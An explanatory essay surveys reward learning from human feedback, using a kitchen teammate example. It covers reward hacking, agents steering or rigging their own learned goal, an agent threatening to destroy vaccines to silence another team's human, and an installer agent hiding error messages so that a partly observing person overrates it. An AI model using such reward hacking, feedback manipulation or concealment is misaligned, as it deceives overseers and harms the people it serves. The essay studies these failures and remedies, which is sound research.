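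In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) found that several of the methods they tested eventually learned good policies, but performance went up and down as more labels arrived, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in behaviour. They consider such methods impractical without a true score, since nobody could tell which version of the agent to keep.

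The human's labels are still independent evidence, but a comparison only ranks two clips. If every recent clip shows the agent standing in the corner with its dish, she can say which one is less bad, but the program learns nothing about how much the agent's behaviour has worsened. The program would have to pair recent clips with older ones to detect the decline.

A teammate makes the problem harder to notice because she can do the agent's work for it. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired trained agents with people and with models of people in Overcooked. They argue that people may compensate for an idle or inflexible partner, so a high team score can hide the agent's failings. The agents often failed to respond to partners who tried to cooperate, and the score was not necessarily a good guide to how well the team worked together.

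Those agents had trained on the game's own reward, so the study doesn't test whether a human teammate can hide the effects of overoptimising a learned reward. She probably can. Suppose she delivers ten soups in a shift with a helpful agent, six alone at her normal pace, and eight alone if she hurries. If the agent stands idle in its corner and she hurries, deliveries fall by only 20%, even though the agent contributes nothing. Her effort could also distort the labels. Clips of the idle agent would still end in deliveries, so she might prefer them to clips with no delivery, and the network would then predict a higher reward for standing in the corner.

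Running some shifts without the agent would show how much it contributes. Biswas and colleagues suggest counting *constructive interdependencies*, in which one player's action makes another player's action possible and the object involved ends up serving the goal. An onion that the agent puts on the counter counts if the human uses it in a soup, but passing the same onion back and forth does not. The count can be computed without access to the team reward, though someone has to describe the task's goal and what each action requires. It also measures how much the players rely on each other rather than how much the team benefits. In a kitchen where each cook works faster alone, a good team would have a low count.

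### Fresh labels and cautious predictions

Ibarz and colleagues' results support collecting labels on current behaviour for as long as the agent trains. At three to five seconds per query, their full schedule of 6,800 labels would take a person six to nine hours for each game. Labelling also catches a loophole only after the agent exploits it often enough for someone to see it in a clip. Labelling can stop once the agent stops learning, but an agent that keeps learning after deployment needs labels for as long as it is in use.

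New labels cannot correct mistakes that a labeller makes consistently. When Ibarz and colleagues used human labels, the labeller tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating pointless behaviour. A separate problem is that the agent's behaviour may change how people answer.

Another option is to distrust predictions that the labels don't support well. RUNE pays the agent a bonus where its reward networks disagree, whereas a *pessimistic* agent loses reward there:

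$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t, a_t)$$

If three networks give the corner 100, 2 and 0 points, the mean is 34 and the standard deviation 47. With β = 1, the agent receives −13 for standing there, so it has no reason to stay. A designer could use both rules without conflict by applying RUNE's bonus while labels are still arriving and the penalty afterwards.

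The penalty works only if the networks disagree. They all learn from the same labels, so they may well share an error, as they could with the bowl on the passing counter. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles and pessimism reduced the harm from overoptimisation, though one concludes that ensembles do not eliminate it. Ibarz and colleagues dropped their ensemble because training several networks slowed the updates and did not improve the choice of queries.

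Huang and colleagues developed a pessimistic alternative to best-of-N that has the best regret guarantee possible in their setting, up to constant factors, and proved that drawing more candidates does not make it worse. They tested both methods on school mathematics problems, using an existing reward model. With best-of-N, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the learned reward kept increasing. With the pessimistic method, the learned reward levelled off and accuracy didn't fall. However, the designer has to set how cautious the method is, and a cautious agent will sometimes reject a rare plan that really is worth 100.

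### Staying close to known behaviour

A designer can also limit how far the agent departs from a reference policy. The usual method for language models is to reduce the reward as the KL divergence from the reference policy grows. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and it did not increase the gold score reached at any given KL divergence. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

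KL divergence may also be the wrong measure of distance. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the χ² divergence between the situations each policy visits, which grows much faster when a policy seeks out something rare. Always standing in the corner has a KL divergence of 6.9 from the recorded behaviour and a χ² divergence of 999. The paper proves the following bound, in which $J$ is the average reward per timestep, σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy $\pi_0$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the learned and true rewards under that policy:

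$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_{\hat r}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The true reward must therefore improve whenever the gain in learned reward is large enough compared with the distance from the reference policy. In the corner example, the learned reward rises from 0.5 to 100 points per timestep, a gain of 23.6 standard deviations. The correlation is 0.66, so the distance term is 23.7, and the bound allows a loss of about 0.40 points per timestep. If the human delivers nothing alone, the team loses this amount, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

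If the distance term were used as a penalty on the learned reward, it would subtract 99.9 points per timestep when the agent stands in the corner. This is slightly more than the 99.5 the agent gains there, so the agent would do better to keep to the recorded behaviour. But the size of the penalty depends on the correlation ρ, which cannot be measured without the true reward. A designer with restricted access to that reward would have to estimate ρ from labels or choose a cautious value.

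The method also assumes a reference policy worth staying close to. In one of the paper's traffic simulations, the reference policy was human driving. The hacking policy stopped cars indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which people hardly ever do. An agent that starts out acting at random has no comparable policy to stay close to. The DeepMind playhouse agent had one because it first learned to imitate people in its own role. A kitchen team could record two human cooks for the same purpose. But the closer the agent stays to what the cooks did, the less it can improve on it.

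### Keeping some judgements out of training

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that a high score from the reward model is not enough, and that the final system also needs safety tests and evaluation with human judgements kept out of training. These judgements are the closest substitute for the missing score. For example, a designer could periodically ask people whether they prefer a shift with the current agent or one with an earlier version, and stop training when they start to prefer the earlier version.

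Such a test is slow. Watching 100 pairs of five-minute shifts takes almost 17 hours, and if people prefer the earlier version in 60 of the pairs, the result is still only two standard errors from an even split. Short clips would be quicker, but a clip can't show whether the human had to rush for the rest of the shift. The designer also can't add the judgements to the training data without losing the independent check. If she uses the same small set of judgements to choose among many versions of the agent, she starts to optimise against that set too.

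### Starting from a written reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It does not learn the reward from nothing. A person writes a reward function that captures the goal roughly, and the program learns a correction $g$ from preferences:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. The human then compares the agent's complete runs with runs of a reference policy, which helps reveal behaviour that scores well but looks wrong. Training makes the correction to the written reward fit her answers, but also pulls it towards zero on pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. Where the written reward ranked a pair wrongly, training favours lowering the reward of the rejected run over raising that of the preferred one.

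Suppose the written reward is 20 points per delivery, and the agent delivers a soup by shoving the human out of the way. The human prefers a run in which the reference policy delivers nothing and leaves her alone. The correction could match her preference by making idleness worth more than 20 points or by penalising shoving, and the method favours the penalty. This suits written rewards that reward bad behaviour too highly. The pull of the correction towards zero weakens over time, so the method can still correct other kinds of error.

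The researchers tested the method on four tasks in which earlier work had found reward hacking: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a simulated patient, controlling self-driving cars in traffic, and watering tomatoes in a small grid. A script computed the labels from the true reward, and each result is the average of three runs. On all four tasks, within the label budgets, the method matched or outperformed every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. Its policies always outperformed the reference policy. The method still matched or outperformed the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

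They also prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free labels based on regret, comparisons that cover every run either policy can produce, and a correction that fits them all. The labels in the experiments were noisy and based on summed reward, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them. The guarantee is also weak if the reference policy is poor.

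The method is only partly suited to settings where access to the reward is restricted. The agent doesn't need to receive the true reward, so a designer who can write a rough version of the goal could use the method. In the kitchen, she might start with points for deliveries and use the labels to add the human's preferences about space at the stove. If the goal is hidden from her too, or nobody can write a rough version, the method has no starting reward to correct. One of the alternatives that performed worse also compared the agent's runs with the reference policy's but learned its reward from scratch, so the comparisons alone do not explain the method's advantage.

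Repair did not make every reward safe to optimise indefinitely. When the researchers trained agents for longer on the repaired rewards, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

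## Incentives that distort the feedback

The agent that stands in the corner with its dish exploits an error in the learned reward that it did not cause. An agent can also gain by changing the feedback. If the cook judges each shift mostly by how the kitchen looks at the end, an agent that idles for an hour and then tidies up gets good labels. More labels would expose the mistake about the corner but wouldn't help here, because the new labels would be distorted too. People can also distort the feedback when several of them share an agent and want different things from it.

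### An agent that can steer its own goal

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time. Let h be the complete record of what the agent did and observed. A learning process uses this record to give each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h). If R(h) is the total reward that R assigns to the record, a policy π has the value

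$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

The record h affects both the score and the choice of reward function. An agent can therefore raise V by doing well under a difficult reward function, or by producing a record that makes an easy one more likely.

In the paper's example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 and medicine 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child asks the mother even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 under either goal, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

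A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. With μ standing for the possible worlds, this means that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact. A weaker condition is that the process be *unriggable*. The reward function that the agent expects to learn, averaged over everything that might happen, must then be the same for every policy:

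$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R \quad \text{does not depend on } \pi$$

If each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, the process is unriggable, since asking either one leads to banking half the time. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask decides the career.

This weaker condition allows odd behaviour. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should try to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The goal is still a white win half the time and a black win half the time, so the process counts as unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

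Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid containing the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. Without an answer, its reward was an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers, so the money was worth 4.9 points after the penalty for one step. By the parents' standard, the agent scored −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

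When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It earned 2.45 points on average, compared with 5.0 for an agent that followed the mother's answer. That comparison depends on the researchers' decision to count the mother's answer as correct. The agent's refusal to ask is a clearer failure, since both parents would have given the same answer.

### Which designs create the incentive

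Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write one that is easy to maximise and put that in. If it is told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it can still tamper with the envelope, but doing so doesn't change its goal.

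The third design works in principle for any learning process, but someone has to estimate what the human would have said in circumstances that never arose. This is especially awkward for a teammate, because many of the cook's wishes concern how the agent works beside her, and she might never form them if the agent weren't there.

PEBBLE and the method of Christiano and colleagues mostly avoid the incentive in another way, by training the agent on the current reward network as if it were permanent. The objective contains no term for how later labels will change the network, so the agent gains nothing by planning to influence them. A design that made the cook's future approval the reward would create the incentive. In Coroiu and colleagues' virtual warehouse, people's feedback was more often positive when they were asked for it just after a delivery than when they volunteered it. An agent that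 maximised approval and could choose when to ask would probably learn to ask just after a delivery.

In an assistance game, the reward parameter θ is fixed before play begins, so an agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't steer its goal. This protection depends on the agent's model of the human.

Suppose the agent that found the old pot of soup on the stove always takes the cook's silence to mean she has abandoned it. The agent can then wait until she is in the pantry, reach for the pot, hear no objection and empty it. An agent that accounted for her absence would learn nothing from her silence and would leave the pot alone.

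Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while the agent runs to be riggable. This conflicts with the advice to keep collecting labels, at least for agents that plan ahead for changes to their own reward. Training on the current network avoids this planning, but it doesn't guarantee that the labels are right.

### Manipulating another team's human

With several teams, an agent may also gain by changing what a different agent learns. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, describe two teams that make vaccines, each with a human and an agent. Team M contains the manipulator and team T its target. The reward for team j has the same form as in the paperclip example:

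$$R_j = \theta_j N_1 + (1-\theta_j) N_2$$

$N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of vaccines of each type produced. Only the humans know their own θ. They state which type they prefer, and each agent then makes either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. Team M's agent can also commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines.

The paper gives no worked numbers, but a calculation shows how the threat benefits team M if $N_1$ and $N_2$ include both teams' output. Suppose θ is 0.9 for team M and 0.1 for team T. If both humans are honest, the agents make 90 of each type between them, and each team gets 90 points. Now suppose team M's agent threatens to destroy everything unless team T's human stays silent. If she does, her agent has no evidence of what she wants, so it makes 50 of each. Team M gets 131 points and team T gets 59. She still does best by staying silent, because refusing would leave her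 with nothing. Carrying out the threat would leave team M with nothing too, so the example depends on team M's agent being able to commit to it.

The threat can benefit team M even before its agent knows what its human wants. If the two humans' preferences are unrelated, the 90 vaccines that an honest team T would make are worth 45 points to team M on average, while 50 of each type are always worth 50 points.

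Ward and colleagues propose giving the agents a *shared value prior*, the assumption that all humans want similar things. In the vaccine game, this means that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. If the humans then name different vaccines, one θ must be above one half and the other below it, so both lie between 4/9 and 5/9. Making 90 of one type beats making 50 of each only if θ for that type is above 5/9, so Team M's agent learns from the disagreement that it should make 50 of each. It would not learn this if it silenced the other human, so it has a reason to listen to her.

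In this game, however, the information is worth very little. If θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, two humans this similar would name different vaccines only about once in 36 games, and knowing that they differed would gain team M's agent at most 5 points. The prior's main effect is to remove the conflict of interest. An honest team T would usually make 90 of the vaccine that team M also prefers, which is worth about 67 points to team M on average, while a silenced team T would make output worth 50.

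The assumption misleads an agent when the humans' preferences differ. If θ is 0.9 for one human and 0.1 for the other, an agent that trusts the prior hears two different answers and concludes that its own human is almost indifferent. If only team M's agent makes this mistake, team M gets 59 points instead of 90. If both agents make it, each team gets 100, but only because two lots of 50 come to more than 90.

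Even a correct prior may protect people only for a while. In a comment under Ward's post about the work, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called it a temporary solution at best, because an agent that has learned all it can about its reward has no further reason to listen to people and can start manipulating them. Ward and colleagues list the same drawback. They also warn that an agent might interrogate the other human for as much information as possible. Another commenter pointed out that, with many humans, an agent could learn enough from some and manipulate the rest.

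Manipulation also harms anyone who later tries to learn from the target's behaviour. In a longer informal account with the same title, Ward (2022) gives a theorem that if a manipulator can make a person do anything, and doesn't care which people end up doing what, the person's behaviour contains no information about her reward. Even an observer who only suspects such manipulation, and can't rule it out, has the same difficulty learning her reward.

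### Labels from someone who sees only part of it

An agent can receive misleading labels without any plan to influence them. If the cook has her back turned when the agent drops an onion on the floor, she sees only that the onion reached the pot. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what the standard method learns from such a person. Let τ be what really happened, o(τ) the part she sees, and G(τ) the true return. She considers the possible explanations τ′ for what she saw and gives each a probability B. Her preferences then follow the return she expects:

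$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

If what happened fully determines what she sees, the standard method learns this function from unlimited labels, up to an added constant. An agent that maximises it does whatever looks best to her.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. It has installed some drivers and can now stop, try to install a second package, or try with a command that suppresses error messages. A success is worth 11 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5, and stopping 1. After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped. If the installation works half the time, and a person who sees that log thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not, the options compare as follows:

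| Choice | True return | How it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Install with normal messages | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The assistant learns to hide errors. With these numbers, honest installation looks better to the person only if she thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6, so even a probability of 1/2 is not enough.

Too much suspicion also does harm. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and the person suspects a hidden failure 90% of the time. Stopping is the right choice and is worth 1 point, but to the person it appears to be worth −4.4. The assistant instead tries the installation with normal messages, for an expected return of −2.5, because a visible failure shows that it is hiding nothing.

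Lang and colleagues describe two problems. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent makes the person overestimate it more than she would the best policy, and so looks better. In *overjustification*, the agent gives up true return to stop her underestimating it. They prove that the agent must show at least one of these behaviours if what the person sees has no randomness and the policy that looks best is not the best one.

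As a remedy, Lang and colleagues test including the person's beliefs in the model of her labels. This led to the best policy in three of four simulated cases where the standard method failed. In one of those three, the labels still left the return partly undetermined, and they attribute the success to luck. The remaining ambiguity comes from events that look identical. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the labels determine only an average value for the two. A designer would also have to know what the person believes, which varies from person to person.

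These experiments used simulated people and tiny tasks. For language models, Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour emerges when human evaluators see only part of what happened or have little time.

A teammate has both problems, since she has her own job to do. A recording could show her what she didn't see during the shift, unless the camera missed it too, so labels she gives afterward may be more accurate than approval she gives at the time.

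### People who misreport what they want

A single human who shares the agent's payoff has no reason to mislead it about the goal, but when an agent serves several people, each may have one. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which the agent tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, while each person cares only about her own.

They use a version of the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown rewards. The arms could be soups, for example. Each person knows exactly how much she likes each soup, and the values she gives them add up to 1. In every round, the agent either picks a soup itself or lets one of the people pick. It sees which soup the person picks but not how much she enjoys it.

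When there is only one cook, her first honest choice reveals the best soup, but honest choices by two cooks may not reveal the best soup for the pair. Suppose one cook values onion soup at 0.51 and tomato at 0.49, and another values mushroom at 0.51 and tomato at 0.49. The agent sees one vote for onion and one for mushroom. Either soup gives the pair a total of 0.51, while tomato would give 0.98. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people, regret can grow in proportion to the length of the game even when everyone chooses perfectly.

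People may also choose dishonestly. Say there are three cooks and the agent makes the soup with the most votes, breaking ties at random. The first cook votes for onion and the second for tomato. The third values mushroom at 0.5, tomato at 0.4 and onion at 0.1. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for tomato, tomato wins and she gets 0.4.

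Better voting rules can't remove this problem entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if people may have any preferences at all, a deterministic rule is safe from dishonest voting only if one person dictates the result or at most two results are possible. Fickinger and colleagues apply this theorem to agents that learn from demonstrations. A related theorem shows that rules involving chance are safe only if they are random mixtures of similarly unattractive rules.

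Both theorems assume that voting does not directly affect the voter's payoff. In the bandit game it does, because a person has to eat the soup she picks. If the third cook counts that meal as much as the soup the agent makes afterwards, she votes honestly, since honesty gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculate that with three voters and three options, a third of all possible preferences give a person some reason to lie when her vote has no direct effect on her payoff, compared with a ninth when her own choice counts as much as the agent's.

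More rounds of choosing strengthen the effect. The first paper proves that if each person picks T times and the agent then picks once, anyone who is honest less than a fraction γ of the time would do better to be honest throughout, provided that

$$T > \frac{R^*}{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}$$

Here R\* is the value of her favourite option and Δ is how much less she values the next best. She loses at least (1 − γ)TΔ by lying in a fraction 1 − γ of her turns, and she can gain at most R\* from the agent's one choice. For the third cook, R\* is 0.5 and Δ is 0.1, so once she has more than 50 turns, she can't gain overall by being honest less than 90% of the time.

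The weakness is that the agent acts only once. By the same reasoning, if it made soup for 1,000 days, she might need 50,000 turns. An agent is most useful when it does far more of the work than the people who teach it, but this is also when they lose the least by lying, relative to what they could gain.

If someone has a motive to mislead, a cook's actions during a shift are better evidence than preference labels, because the results affect the cook, whereas a labeller loses nothing by choosing the wrong clip.

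Exaggeration can work as well as lying about a favourite. Fickinger and colleagues consider an agent that tries to match the average of everyone's demonstrations. If one cook uses two spoons of pepper and another wants four, honest demonstrations lead the agent to use three. The second cook can get her four spoons by using six in her demonstration. They show that a person can compute the best exaggeration quickly even in larger problems. They also compare this to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters got it to make racist comments, partly by feeding it extreme messages.

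Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend this analysis to preference labels. The aim is to maximise average reward across a group of labellers. Each labeller has her own reward function and may answer queries as if she had a different one. The paper proves that one strategic labeller can make an existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. In the proof, she shifts the policy in her favour by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

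A method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the voting theorem to show that, with k labellers, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, however many labels it has. The reward can be this low because the method may always obey one person when the others want the opposite, or always choose between the same two options when everyone dislikes both.

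One proposed compromise uses the median. The program fits a separate reward function to each person's labels, takes the median weight for each feature, and uses a cautious estimate to allow for limited data. If three cooks want two, three and four spoons of pepper, both the mean and the median are three. If the third cook asks for ten instead, the mean rises to five but the median stays at three. The remaining incentive to misreport shrinks as each person gives more labels, provided those labels cover the range of possible behaviour well.

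This guarantee requires that the agent can adjust every feature independently. That is often impossible in a kitchen, where faster service may mean less space at the stove. The bound on lost reward also contains a term that shrinks only as the number of labellers grows, so the bound is weak for a team of two or three.

### Honest labels that conflict

Even if everyone reported their preferences honestly, someone would still have to decide what the agent should maximise. A single human's reward can serve as the team reward, but the wishes of three humans must first be combined. Suppose three cooks value onion soup at 10, 10 and 0, and tomato soup at 6 each. A *utilitarian* rule, which maximises the total, picks onion, by 20 to 18. An *egalitarian* rule, which maximises the value to the worst-off person, picks tomato, because that person gets 6 instead of 0. Fickinger and colleagues describe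 both rules and use the utilitarian one.

A designer who pools everyone's labels into one dataset also chooses a rule for combining them, perhaps without realising it. Siththaranjan and colleagues, cited by Kleine Buening and colleagues, showed that the standard method implicitly uses the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats on people's ballots. This rule favours options that win often, even if narrowly. It also gives labellers a reason to rank a strong rival to their favourite lower than they actually prefer it.

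Pooling labels hides strong objections in particular. Suppose two cooks each prefer onion to tomato by 2 points, while a third, who is allergic to onions, prefers tomato by 10. The total favours tomato by 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two choose onion 88% of the time and the third almost never does, so 59% of the pooled labels favour onion. A single network fitted to these labels gives onion a higher reward than tomato, by about 0.35. Making the third cook's objection ten times stronger would hardly change the labels.

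Fitting a reward function for each person keeps more of this information, but the program then has to put the rewards on a common scale. As with separate teachers for each agent, the scale determines whose wishes count most. One solution is to make each person's values add up to 1, as in the bandit game, but this treats someone who cares a great deal about soup the same as someone who barely minds what she eats.

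Another possibility is to let people make the final choice. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that shortlists options for people whose tastes differ and who sometimes misjudge what they would like. The algorithm doesn't learn from preference labels, but it has to serve everyone with the same policy. It can help a person even when its ranking differs from hers. In the paper's example, a driver choosing alone mistakes her second-best route for the best one 10% of the time. When a navigation app offers her only the best and worst routes, she always chooses correctly, because the second-best route is no longer an option.

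The choice between total welfare and individual benefit also affects whether an algorithm should randomise its shortlist. Song and colleagues prove that an algorithm that maximises total welfare never needs to. But they find cases in which only a partly random algorithm leaves every type of person better off than they would be choosing alone.
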